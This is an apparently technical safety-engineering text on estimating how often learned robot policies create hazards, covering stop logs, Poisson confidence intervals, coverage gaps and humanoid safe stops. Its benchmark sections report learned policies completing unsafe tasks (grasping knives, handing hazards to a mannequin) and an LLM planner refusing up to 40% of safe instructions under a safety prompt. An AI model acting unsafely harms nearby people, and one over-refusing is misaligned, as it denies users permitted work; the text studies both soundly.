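Some drives can't perform a category 0 stop without contacts. According to Kollmorgen's *wiring example emergency stop stop category 0*, the servo amplifier shown can't achieve one alone and needs hard-wired electromechanical components. Some designers also want a contactor as a second way to cut the power. IEC gives the example of a drive whose STO reaches SIL 2 and that can claim SIL 3 when combined with a contactor. If STO alone is dependable enough for protective stops, the contactor doesn't have to open at every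 one. Opening it once a day would still reveal a weld within a day, and at 365 operations a year its T10D would be more than 3,500 years.

Controlled stops depend on a working drive and power supply. Schneider Electric's *Run-On Motions of the Robot for Risk Analysis* warns that if the control system loses power, the brakes close and the robot leaves its planned path. The company recommends a buffered supply, which keeps the controls running long enough for a category 1 stop. If the drive fails, the brakes must stop the arm, so they need regular tests even on a robot that seldom uses them.

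How much a policy wears the hardware therefore depends on which limits it triggers. If the example arm used the same stop categories as the Universal Robots arm, a person approaching it would trigger a category 2 stop, which causes almost no wear on the contacts or brakes, but pushing too hard against a jammed part could trigger a category 0 stop. Brakes with the same 20,000-use life as Epson's would last ten years only if no more than about 1 in 18 of the arm's stops were category 0.

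A policy update could reduce total stops but wear out the brakes sooner. If a new policy halved the arm's stops to 17,520 a year but raised category 0 stops from 1,000 to 4,000, the brakes would last 5 years instead of 20. A counter of total stops would show an improvement, so maintenance staff need a separate count for each stop category.

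## Estimating a policy's demand rate from safety-function logs

A stop counter shows how fast the hardware wears, but not how often the policy puts people in danger. The running example assumes that 1 activation in 50 is a true demand. To replace that assumption with a measurement, an engineer has to remove the activations that were not true demands from the stop log, then divide the number left by the right number of hours.

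### From stop entries to demands

Suppose the example arm receives a new policy and runs for four weeks, or 672 hours. It still stops four times an hour, so the log has 2,688 entries. The other numbers in the table are illustrative too.

| Step | Events left | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read the raw log | 2,688 | 672 |
| Keep the separation monitor's stops while the policy controlled the arm | 2,400 | 672 |
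| Merge repeated stops that had one cause | 1,500 | 672 |
| Count only the hours when the arm could have hurt someone | 1,500 | 500 |
| Keep only the stops that prevented an injury | 12 | 500 |

A log entry may record which safety function acted but not why. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid robot behind a light curtain. Either a person or the robot can interrupt the curtain, and both trigger the same stop. To tell which one did, the engineer needs a second record, such as video or the arm's position and commands.

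*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) reports such a record from two working robot cells. Each cell had a depth camera, and software tracked the people nearby and labelled each one as working at the cell or just passing. The camera is not connected to the safety system, so a wrong label can distort the statistics without weakening the protection.

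When a separation monitor triggers a stop, the person and the policy have usually both contributed. An engineer can estimate the total demand rate without analysing the cause further, but to predict what retraining would change, they also need to record whether the policy was driving the arm towards the person or working normally when the person stepped in.

Merging combines repeated stops into one event. Someone who stands at the edge of the zone reading a label may trip the monitor six times in a minute, which creates six log entries for one event. The engineer should fix the merging rule before looking at the results, for example by treating all stops within a minute of each other as one event. Recording the number of stops in each event is also useful, because a failed safety function could miss every demand in a burst. The humanoid's design limits such repeats, since an operator has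 to clear the light curtain and acknowledge each stop before the robot moves again.

The arm creates no demands while it waits for a reset, stands idle or works in an empty hall. The 12 demands give a rate of 0.018 per hour over all 672 hours, or 0.024 per hour over the 500 exposed hours. Both rates are correct, but λ and PFH refer to operating hours, so an engineer must multiply the higher rate by the exposed share of the time, here 74%, before combining it with them.

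### Judging what would have happened without the stop

The last step in the table removes over 99% of the remaining events, and it depends most on judgment.

Video review is the most direct method, and the volume is manageable. In *Stow* (2025), human annotators checked the outcomes of 100,000 attempts by an Amazon robot to pack items into fabric storage pods. The example arm stops about that many times in three years. But the annotators could see what had happened to each item, whereas someone reviewing a stop has to judge whether an accident would have happened without it.

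Reviewers will therefore disagree about which events count as demands. If two reviewers agree on 12 demands and disagree on another eight, the estimated rate could be anywhere from 0.024 to 0.040 per hour, before accounting for statistical uncertainty.

Reviewing only a sample saves time but loses most of the precision, because demands are rare among stops. A random sample of 150 of the 1,500 events would contain about one demand on average. If the reviewer finds exactly one, the 95% confidence interval for the demand rate runs from 0.0005 to 0.11 per hour. It is better to screen all the events automatically, for example by distance and arm speed, and have people review every one that might have been dangerous.

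Simulation can replace some of the judgment, because an engineer can replay a stop with the safety function switched off. The motion recorded on a real arm ends at the stop, so the simulation has to run the policy onwards from there and assume what the person would have done. The count will be too high if the simulated person keeps walking and too low if they always jump back.

Human intervention can also distort measurements from real collisions. *CostNav* (2025) reports eight outdoor runs with a 50-kilogram delivery robot, which hit an obstacle in three. In two of those, a safety operator stopped the robot before the collision ended, so the recorded change in speed understates how hard the robot would have hit otherwise.

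### The rate and its uncertainty

If demands arrive independently and at a constant rate *d*, the number in *t* hours follows a Poisson distribution with mean dt. The best estimate is the count divided by the time:

12 / 500 = 0.024 demands per hour.

The 95% interval runs from 0.012 to 0.042. At a true rate of 0.012, 12 or more demands would occur in 500 hours only 2.5% of the time, and at 0.042, 12 or fewer would be equally unlikely. For *n* events, engineers can calculate the limits from the chi-squared distribution:

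lower limit = χ²(0.025; 2n) / (2t), upper limit = χ²(0.975; 2n + 2) / (2t).

The upper limit is more than three times the lower one. This gap hardly matters for the example arm, whose hazard frequency stays close to λ, but it matters when demands are rare compared with tests, which is also when the log contains the fewest events.

The required PFD for the robot beside the walkway allows the policy to swing past the edge of the workspace about three times a year, and the designer expects two. After a year with exactly two trips, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is 6.3 a year, about twice what the design allows. If the trips continue at two a year, it takes about nine years of operation to show at the same confidence level that the rate is below three.

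#### A check for clustering

The Poisson interval is too narrow if demands come in clusters that the merging step missed. A simple check is to divide the exposed time into equal blocks and compare the variance of the demand counts per block with their mean. The two should be about equal for a Poisson process.

Suppose the 12 demands fall into ten blocks of 50 hours as 0, 0, 5, 0, 1, 0, 4, 0, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 3.3, so the variance-to-mean ratio is 2.7. Multiplying this ratio by 9, the number of blocks minus one, gives 24.7. This exceeds the chi-squared distribution's 5% threshold of 16.9, so chance is a poor explanation for the clustering. The engineer should look for what the two busy blocks had in common, such as a new part that the policy handles badly or a visiting team.

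If no cause is found, a rough correction is to divide both the events and the hours by 2.7, as if there had been 4.4 independent events. The estimate stays at 0.024 per hour, but the interval widens to about 0.007–0.06. With so few events, the check can easily miss moderate clustering, so finding none would be weak evidence that the events were independent.

### When the log contains no demands

If a log records no demands in *t* hours, the 95% upper limit on the demand rate *d* is about 3/*t*, because the probability of seeing none, e^(−*dt*), falls to 5% when *dt* is about 3. After 500 hours without a demand, the rate could still be 0.006 per hour, or about 53 demands in a year of continuous operation.

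| Rate to support | Hours needed with no event | One arm running nonstop | Hours needed with one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per hour | 300 | 12.5 days | 470 |
| One a year | 26,000 | 3 years | 42,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 470,000 |

The second row is the boundary of low-demand mode, and the third is the IEC 61508 limit for an uncertified control system.

A policy that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires completing the full hours without an event. To have a 74% chance, its true rate must be a tenth of the target. Anyone planning such a test should therefore allow for some events and a longer run.

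### What distorts the count

A safety function that has failed logs no stops, so the demands it misses are absent from the record and the estimated rate falls while people are unprotected. On a busy robot, a long gap in the log is a useful warning. At four stops an hour around the clock, a four-hour gap would occur by chance about once in 250 years. An automatic alert for such gaps could reveal a failed scanner within the same shift, long before the yearly proof test, though it would miss the loss of one rarely used sector. In halls that empty at night, the alert threshold needs to vary with the traffic. An alert would not help with the arm beside the walkway, where months without a stop are normal.

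Uncertified controls can hide demands on a certified safety function by acting first. The humanoid behind the light curtain also has a laser-based obstacle stop that its designers deliberately left out of the safety argument. Each time this uncertified stop halts the robot early, the certified function may have nothing to log. The logged demand rate therefore applies only while the obstacle stop is working, and a software update that disables the stop could suddenly raise the rate. Engineers can account for this by logging both kinds of stop and working out how many of the uncertified ones prevented a demand.

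Human supervisors have the same effect. In *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026), a wheeled robot and a robot dog covered about 2.8 kilometres of sidewalk routes while an operator took over whenever they approached obstacles or pedestrians or drifted off the walkable area. The paper reports interventions because the takeovers made the collision rate less informative. Similarly, the stop log from a pilot deployment with an attentive supervisor can make a robot look much safer than it would be unsupervised.

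Nuisance stops inflate the number of activations and can also reduce the number of demands. An arm that has just stopped because of dust on the scanner can't hit a person who walks up ten seconds later. So cleaning the scanner could raise the demand rate slightly even though the policy hasn't changed.

The stop rule also affects the count. For *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) recorded laser scans and robot motion while a two-armed robot built ten electric motors with workers present. They then replayed the recordings under different stop rules. Stopping the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of the table added 23% to production time, while the system's own monitor, which slows the robot before stopping it, added 9%. The people and the policy behaved identically under both rules because the recordings were the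 same, so a change in the stop count after someone adjusts a safety zone is not evidence about the policy.

Bajrami and colleagues use the same kind of replay to choose a zone. They run recorded walking paths against several candidate zones and count the stops each one would have caused, separately for workers and passers-by. Since every candidate is tested on the same traffic, differences between shifts don't affect the comparison. In one cell, they proposed reducing the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres. The replay assumes that people would walk the same paths around a smaller zone, but they may change their paths once they notice that they can come closer without stopping the robot.

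The number of people nearby can affect the demand rate more than anything the policy does. Traffic varied considerably between the two cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied. An engineer can partly correct for this by counting demands per approach. If each of the 1,500 merged events counts as an approach, the example arm had three approaches an hour and 8 demands per 1,000 approaches. In a hall with nine approaches an hour, the same policy would produce about 0.072 demands per hour. The correction assumes that people approach the arm in the same way in both halls, but visitors may behave quite differently from staff who know it.

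Collecting this data also requires the workers' cooperation. Bajrami and colleagues found no test customers beyond the two companies that took part, partly because of uncertainty about data protection.

### Data from earlier policy versions

Strictly, when a policy changes, the hours logged with earlier versions no longer count. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* treats changed software as a new item, because a change in design is not a repair. That rule concerns software that performs a safety function, but the reasoning applies equally to a policy.

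This makes low rates very hard to support. A fleet of 100 arms running nonstop accumulates 300,000 hours in about four months. If the manufacturer updates the policy every month, each version accumulates only 73,000 hours, and even a log with no demands would leave an upper limit of 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁵ per hour within a month would take more than 400 arms. A policy that keeps learning while it works has no fixed version to count hours for.

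Pooling is easy to justify if an update cannot change the arm's motion, for example because it only alters the format of the log. After retraining, the engineer needs evidence that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations that cause demands. The mix of demands may have changed even if the totals are similar, so it is better to compare the versions by type of demand, although this leaves fewer events in each comparison.

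It is much easier to show statistically that two policy versions differ than that they are the same. In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion* (2026), an operator intervened 4 times with the new policy and 11 times with one of the older policies on a 400-metre sidewalk route. If both had the same underlying rate, a gap at least that large would occur about 12% of the time. An engineer who pooled data whenever a test found no significant difference could therefore combine data from two policies even though one causes nearly three times as many events as the other.

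A gamma–Poisson update offers a compromise between keeping all the old data and discarding it. The engineer expresses earlier knowledge as a gamma distribution, which works like a record of α events in β hours. After *n* new events in *t* hours, the estimate is

d = (α + n) / (β + t).

Suppose the example arm's previous policy caused 40 demands in 500 exposed hours, or 0.08 per hour. The table shows how the new policy's estimated demand rate changes when the engineer gives those hours different weights and adds the new policy's 12 demands in 500 hours.

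| Weight of the old data | α | β (hours) | Estimate per hour | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 40 | 500 | 0.052 | 0.039–0.067 |
| One tenth | 4 | 50 | 0.029 | 0.017–0.045 |

With the old data at full weight, the interval excludes 0.024, the rate the new policy produced. The two records clearly conflict, since equal rates would produce a split as uneven as 40 to 12 only about once in 10,000 times, so the engineer should not pool them. At a tenth of the weight, the old data make the estimate slightly more cautious without outweighing the new log.

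The weight given to the old policy's data has to be set by judgment, and it matters most when the new policy's log is short. If the old policy caused fewer demands per hour, its data lower the estimate and can hide a bad update for weeks. Until the new policy has enough hours of its own, it is safer to use the old data only when they raise the estimate.

### Published stop and intervention rates

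None of the 2025 and 2026 deployments and papers described here gives a demand rate in the sense of harm prevented. Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues (2026) come closest, with a count of protective stops in *Physical AI for Intralogistics*. They drove a warehouse robot through a test hall with its usual navigation software and with each of three learned policies, for about 30 trials per scenario, and counted how often the safety laser scanner stopped it. They report stops per trial, which can be divided by the average duration of the successful trials to get a rough hourly rate.

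| Scenario and controller | Stops per trial | Seconds per successful trial | Stops per hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Static obstacles** | | | |
| Usual navigation software | 0 | 34.9 | 0 |
| Policy trained in generic simulations | 20.60 | 277.7 | 270 |
| Policy trained in a simulated copy of the hall | 1.70 | 61.0 | 100 |
| The same, with photorealistic images added | 4.41 | 35.0 | 450 |
| **Moving robots** | | | |
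| Usual navigation software | 0.94 | 27.6 | 120 |
| Policy trained in generic simulations | 1.71 | 142.2 | 43 |
| Policy trained in a simulated copy of the hall | 0.75 | 71.2 | 38 |
| The same, with photorealistic images added | 1.29 | 44.0 | 110 |

Among moving robots, the ranking depends on whether stops are counted per trial or per hour. The policy from generic simulations caused nearly twice as many stops per trial as the usual software, but only about a third as many per hour, because it took five times as long to reach the goal. For a warehouse that needs a fixed number of deliveries a day, stops per trip are the fairer comparison. The hazard formulas use stops per hour, multiplied by the longer hours a slow robot has to work.

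The hourly figures are rough because the durations of the failed trials are unknown. The figure of 270 for the policy from generic simulations is especially weak, since that policy reached the goal in only 6.7% of its trials with static obstacles. The obstacles in these two scenarios were robots and carts, so the stops were activations that protected no person. The scenarios were also meant to be difficult, and a normal shift would probably produce far fewer stops per hour.

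Kim and colleagues ran a robot without a fence on a real production line for 5 hours and 10 minutes. It inserted and soldered cables, producing 108 motors, and an uncertified neural monitor slowed or stopped it when workers came close. The paper doesn't report the number of stops, but an operator had to load and unload parts at the cell about every 12 to 15 minutes. If each visit triggered the monitor once, that suggests four or five interventions an hour, close to the example arm's four activations. On this line, the loading schedule would determine most of the activation rate, and a better policy would barely change it.

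The same run had two failed insertions in 324 operations and three temporary stoppages, one caused by a solder jam and two by an operator who forgot to load cables. All five events affect productivity, but none endangered a person.

Papers report intervention rates more often than stop rates, but intervention rates mostly measure task failure. *Habilis-β* (2026) compares two policies on a humanoid that handles parcels and other goods in one-hour runs. The new policy averaged 137.4 seconds between interventions and an older one, π0.5, averaged 46.1 seconds, or about 26 and 78 interventions an hour. An intervention was recorded when the robot exceeded the time limit for a task or an operator aborted the run. Counting each intervention as one failed task gives the reported success rates of 82.7% and 19.6%, so the intervention rate includes harmless fumbles as well as stops by an alarmed operator,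 with equal weight.

People who supervise robots also step in for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and they tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress. A policy that hesitates could therefore have a high intervention rate and a low demand rate, while one that moves towards people quickly and without hesitating could have the reverse.

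The units also vary. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, reports interventions per load of laundry, a rate that fell by 50% on a partner's robots after the model was trained on the partner's own data. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, defines the intervention rate as the share of time steps during which an intervention is active. By that measure, one ten-second stop counts the same as ten one-second stops, although the ten stops operate a contactor ten times as often. The review recommends publishing the detector's specification with any such rate, because the rate is highly sensitive to thresholds and calibration.

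Comparing demand counts can be misleading, as happened with self-driving cars. California required companies testing them to report disengagements, the occasions when the driver took over or the system gave up control. Companies used different criteria and drove on different roads, so a low rate could mean a safer car, an easier route or a driver more reluctant to take over.

Some companies report runs with no failures, and the 3/t rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate for such runs. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a humanoid that loaded sheet metal for more than 1,250 hours. The company counted an intervention whenever a human had to pause or reset the robot, and it aimed for none per shift but did not publish the actual number. Even with no interventions, 1,250 hours would only support a claim that the rate is below 0.0024 per hour,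 or about 21 a year.

In a later demonstration, Figure's humanoids sorted packages for more than 30 hours, according to TechRepublic's *Figure Humanoid Robots Sort Packages Non-Stop in 24/7 Demo*. The company had planned eight hours and extended the run after counting "zero failures". Thirty hours without a failure is evidence of a failure rate below about 0.1 per hour. At 0.1 per hour, an eight-hour run would have no failures 45% of the time, so if a company tried a few such runs and publicized the best one, that run would probably have no failures.

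## Dangerous situations the safety function does not detect

A stop log records only the dangers that the safety function is designed to detect. If the example arm drops a steel part on somebody's foot, the scanner detects nothing unusual and the log records no stop. Such dangers fall outside the function's coverage, *c*, so the function does not detect them even when it works perfectly.

### Adding coverage to the formula

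Let sᵢ be the rate of dangerous situations of type *i* (the same letter stood for a probability earlier), and let cᵢ be the coverage for that type. The hazard frequency is then

h = Σ sᵢ[(1 − cᵢ) + cᵢ × PFDᵢ].

The term 1 − cᵢ represents situations the function misses because of its design, and cᵢ × PFDᵢ represents those it misses because its hardware has failed. The example arm has so many demands that the right PFD is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, which assumes that each demand also reveals any hardware failure.

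Suppose the arm still creates 0.08 dangerous situations an hour, or about 701 a year, but 1% of them are ones that separation monitoring can't detect. The split below is illustrative.

| Type of situation | Situations a year | Coverage | Events a year that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and moving arm too close | 694 | 1 | 0.0026 |
| Part dropped or thrown | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sharp or hot part pressed against a hand | 2 | 0 | 2 |
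| Hand trapped by a slow push | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong object handed to a colleague | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The seven undetected events a year are about 2,700 times the 0.0026 that result from hardware failure. Even if only one in 20 injured someone, there would be 0.35 injuries a year. Undetected situations and hardware failure would contribute equally only if the function missed about 1 dangerous situation in 270,000.

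The cap h ≤ λ doesn't apply to these events, because it assumes that somebody repairs the function after the first one, and here there is nothing to repair. The scanner would still pass a proof test after the accident, and a second channel or a higher SIL would reduce only the 0.0026. The hazard frequency also stays proportional to sᵢ, so an update that doubles the rate of dropped parts doubles the injuries they cause.

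An engineer who treats the policy as permanently failed can therefore apply the bound h ≤ PFH only to hazards with a coverage of 1. For every other hazard, the engineer has to show either that it can't hurt anyone or that the policy rarely creates it.

### Hazards within the speed and force limits

A force limit does not account for pressure. At 50 newtons, the most a Class I robot can exert, a flat pad of one square centimetre puts 0.5 newtons on each square millimetre of skin. At the same speed and force, a blade with an edge 0.1 millimetres wide, touching the skin along 20 millimetres, puts 25 newtons on each square millimetre. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, cites impact thresholds at the shoulder muscle of about 168 newtons for a wedge and 272 for a cylinder.

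A low speed still helps if the hand is free to move away. In *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, Kirschner, Yang and Elshani (2024) used pig feet as stand-ins for human hands and struck them with edged and pointed objects. At the effective masses of lightweight robots, cuts and bone or tendon injuries were unlikely below 0.5 metres per second. That result does not cover a hand resting on a bench, because the bench stops the hand from moving away.

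Some tasks also require contact that would injure a person. *Safely and Autonomously Cutting Meat with a Collaborative Robot Arm* (2024) points out that the knife should touch the meat but not the co-worker, and suggests that such a robot may need extra sensors. Contact force is an even poorer indicator of danger near a hot object. In a simulated pot-lifting run from *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the robot spent about 40% of the time inside the warning zone around a heat source, while its contact force never exceeded the limit.

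An arm can drop its load while its speed, position and force are all within limits. A 2-kilogram part moving at 250 millimetres per second has 0.06 joules of kinetic energy. If the gripper drops it from one metre above the floor, it lands at 4.4 metres per second with about 20 joules. Stopping the arm afterwards doesn't keep the part from falling, and a protective stop may hold a badly gripped part directly above the person who triggered it.

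A robot can hand someone the wrong object without changing any quantity the safety function measures. In *ContactRL* (2025), twelve people exchanged small objects with a robot arm, and the peak contact force was mostly below 3 newtons. Handing over a bottle of the wrong solvent would produce much the same force reading as handing over the right one.

A robot arm pushing slowly can trap someone while its speed and the force at its tool stay low. Suppose the arm closes a hinged cover by pushing with 50 newtons, 600 millimetres from the hinge. A finger caught 20 millimetres from the hinge could take up to 1,500 newtons. Even if the force limit trips, the stopped arm may keep the finger trapped. Robot hands add more pinch points, and the survey found no standard for the pinch and crush hazards of multi-fingered hands.

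### How often learned policies act unsafely

Most of the evidence comes from simulated tests of vision-language-action policies. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that a policy can complete either safely or by a more direct, unsafe route. In one, the policy has to move a coffee can that is supporting a bottle. If it moves the can first, the bottle falls, but the task still counts as completed.

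*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets safety rules, such as closing a jar before lifting it, for 200 tasks and uses a program to check them at every step. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety checks to existing tabletop and kitchen benchmarks without changing the tasks. Lyu and colleagues placed hazards such as heated cookware in 66 scenarios.

| Test | Policies | Tasks | Unsafe share of successful runs |
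|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 4 | 97 | 71% |
| Peng and colleagues, after fine-tuning | 4 | 200 | 6–21% |
| Fan and colleagues, tabletop, policies with over 90% success | 15 | 40 | 17–25% |
| Fan and colleagues, kitchen | 9 | 18 | 38–56% |
| Lyu and colleagues | 4 | 66 | 12.5–37.5% |

An engineer can't use these percentages as values of 1 − c. Many of the violations are toppled or displaced objects that wouldn't hurt anyone, and Fan and colleagues' scenes contain no people. Their checks also cover excessive contact force and joint torque, which a certified limit could detect. Luo and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke mistakes, so ordinary work should produce fewer of them.

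Simulation cannot supply the rate sᵢ either. Peng and colleagues compared three policies in twelve matched settings, with 30 simulated and 30 real runs per setting. Simulated and real success rates correlated strongly (0.91), and simulation correctly ranked the policies by how often they finished a task safely. But the rates of rule violations hardly correlated (0.09).

The behavior also occurs on real arms, not only in simulation. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) paired safe and unsafe instructions that need almost the same motion. They fine-tuned a policy only on safe tasks and gave it 100 trials per instruction. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. In handovers to a soft mannequin representing a baby, it completed 89% of the safe ones and 82% of the hazardous ones. The small gaps suggest that when the policy failed to complete an unsafe task,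 it was mostly because it lacked the skill, not because it was cautious.

In *RedVLA* (2026), researchers placed a knife on the object that a real robot arm was supposed to pick up, or stood cups in the arm's path. The policies controlling the arm, which had succeeded in over 90% of normal trials, grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of these trials. Each task had only ten trials, and a result of nine out of ten would be compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

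Some robots use a language model to plan the steps that a policy then carries out. The planner can introduce a hazard before the arm moves, for example by telling the robot to put a knife down within a child's reach. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 23 models on 1,044 tasks selected for difficulty. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. The models tested were available in November 2025, and newer ones may do better.

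Recognizing a hazard is easier than planning around it. In *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), the best models judged single actions with over 90% accuracy. But the most successful planner completed 78% of the longer household tasks safely, and the others completed less than 65%.

Results are mixed on whether more capable systems are safer. Lyu and colleagues found that unsafe runs made up 37.5% of the weakest policy's successes but only 12.5% of the strongest one's. Among five of the kitchen policies that Fan and colleagues tested, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while the share of safe runs stayed close to half. Among the 18 open models that Zhang and colleagues compared, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, but the share that avoided danger ranged only from 38% to 57%. A higher success rate alone therefore does not justify assuming a lower sᵢ.

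### What mitigations changed

| Mitigation | Unsafe behavior | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| General safety reminder in the instruction (Luo and colleagues) | 70.8% → 70.0% of successful runs | 33.7% → 33.7% |
| Exact description of the hazard (Luo and colleagues) | 70.8% → 73.2% of successful runs | 33.7% → 22.0% |
| Training on pairs of safe and unsafe successes (Fan and colleagues) | 15.0% → 9.2% of all runs | 99.5% → 98.7% |
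| Training on examples of refusal, real arm (Chen and colleagues) | 39.6% → 0.4% of unsafe instructions completed | 46.0% → 47.4% |

Telling a policy to be careful had almost no effect, but training sometimes helped a lot. Refusal training cut hazardous completions by a factor of 99, to 0.4%, although two hazardous completions in 500 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%. If it reduced the example arm's seven undetected events a year by the same factor, 0.07 a year would remain, still 27 times the contribution of hardware failure. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mostly where the safe and unsafe tasks looked alike.

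Training can also raise the total number of violations by making a policy more active. Peng and colleagues calculate the share of runs with a violation by multiplying the share in which the arm touches a relevant object by the share of those runs that break a rule. Fine-tuning π0, the earlier of two policies, raised violations from 16.7% to 23.8% of all runs, although a smaller share of the runs with contact broke a rule. Fine-tuning π0.5 lowered violations from 22.3% to 17.5%, because the share of runs with contact rose from 41% to 84% while the share of those that broke a rule fell from 54% to 21%.

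A second model can check each task before the arm starts it. Chen and colleagues tried this with a vision-language model, which caught 77% of unsafe tasks on average and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but missed every case in which the robot would have damaged or thrown away someone's belongings. At the same detection rate on the example arm, 1.6 of the seven events would remain. The model has no PFH either, so an engineer could not claim its 77% as coverage by a certified function.

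Stricter checking can make a robot less useful. In *MADRA* (2025), a safety prompt led a planner to refuse 85% of unsafe instructions but also up to 40% of safe ones. A debate between several models raised correct refusals to 92% and still let the robot complete 73% of safe tasks. If a robot refused 40% of safe instructions, staff would have another reason to bypass its protection.

### Removing the hazard by design

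Machinery engineers would reply that a protective stop isn't expected to cover every hazard, because the risk assessment in ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, comes first. The designer lists the hazards, removes what they can by changing the machine or the task, and uses safety functions for what is left. On the example arm, a gripper that stays closed without power and a raised edge on the bench might keep all three parts from falling. Rounding the parts' edges before they reach the bench would prevent cuts.

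Assessing hazards in advance works well for a task with fixed limits. ISO's 2021 technical report gives the example of a packaging robot that learns how to load pieces of random sizes onto a pallet. The load must stay within a set size and weight, so the learning adds no hazards beyond those already assessed.

Fan and colleagues' results provide some support for changing the task instead of the policy. On 26 of 58 tasks, even the policy with the fewest violations broke a rule in some of its successful runs. On one of these tasks, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. On the other 32 tasks, at least one policy succeeded without any violation, so a better policy could help there.

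The reply is harder to apply to a general-purpose policy, because the assessor has no fixed list of tasks. The danger often lies in how objects relate to each other, as with the bottle on the coffee can, so a list of dangerous objects is not enough. Pairing each of 200 objects with every possible neighbor and ten possible actions gives about 400,000 combinations, which would take about 6,600 hours to assess at one minute each. ISO/IEC's report on AI and functional safety, reproduced in Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the lack of a predefined specification among the problems of verifying AI.

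Alternatively, the safety limits could adapt to what the robot is holding. *On making robots understand safety* (2012) proposes a supervisor that calculates safe speeds from the arm's effective mass and the shape of the surface that could strike someone. An engineer can enter the shape of a permanently mounted tool. But if the policy picks up whatever lies in the bin, the supervisor would have to recognize each object and how the gripper holds it, so a certified function would depend on the kind of perception that is hard to certify.

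Limits on the hardware are more robust because they apply to every task. If the arm can lift only 0.2 kilograms, and no higher than 20 centimetres above the bench, a part that falls onto the bench lands with 0.4 joules instead of 20. Extra sensors could detect other hazards. Fan and colleagues found that a tilted load usually stayed tilted for dozens of control steps, whereas excessive contact force typically lasted no more than four, so a tilt sensor would have more time to respond than a force sensor.

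Limits on weight, height or force don't prevent the arm from handing over the wrong bottle. The designer can keep dangerous bottles out of the arm's reach, or the operator can measure how often the policy picks the wrong one. Since a wrong handover doesn't trigger a stop, someone has to check handovers that appeared to go well. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 handovers and find no mistakes. Retraining the policy could make that evidence obsolete.

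## Legged robots whose safe stop depends on the policy

A safety function can also injure someone when it works as designed. When the example arm loses power, its brakes close and it stays where it is. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright, so if it loses power in mid-stride it falls, possibly onto the person who triggered the stop. Its safe state is a balanced standstill, which lasts only while the sensors, the battery and the balance controller (often a learned policy) keep working.

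How quickly a walking robot can stop also depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground it can slow down quickly, but with one foot in the air it generally has to place that foot before it can stand still. The designer of a robot arm can shorten the separation distance by making the arm stop faster, but beyond some point, stopping a walking robot faster makes it more likely to fall.

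The argument that treats the policy as permanently failed doesn't work for these robots because it assumes that stopping is harmless. If an engineer sets the balance controller's probability of failure to 1, they must assume that the robot falls at every stop. If they rely on the controller to keep the robot upright, it becomes part of the safety function. Its usage level in ISO/IEC's classification is then A1, and the 2024 report gives no adequate method for that level if the technology is Class III.

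### The Siemens humanoid cell

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a Siemens feasibility study from August 2026, calls this problem the fail-passive gap, because machinery standards assume that a machine becomes safe when it loses power. The team built a protective system from certified parts around a Unitree G1 to find out how much of a humanoid's stop function can already be safety-rated. The robot carried small cubes between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

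When someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller sends a stop command over an industrial wireless network. A software controller on the robot then commands the walking policy to halt, but no contactor cuts the power. If messages stop arriving, a watchdog timer triggers the same halt.

For comparison, the team cites PFH values from a Siemens example of an ordinary emergency stop, in which two contactors cut the power.

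| Stage | PFH per hour, ordinary emergency stop | Same stage in the humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Certified devices, PFH not yet calculated |
| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Certified controller, PFH not yet calculated |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Wireless link, unrated computer and walking policy, no PFH |
| Total | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | None |

The contactors in the ordinary system are simple to certify, but the humanoid has no equivalent. Its onboard computer has no safety rating and runs both the walking policy and the software that receives the stop command. A single computer crash could therefore disable the stop and the robot's balance at the same time.

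The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill, longer than all the earlier steps combined. The team puts the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell. The total includes a normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the watchdog allows up to 192. The longer delay raises the total to nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance to 2.04 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, so the team restricts its speed and the points it can walk to.

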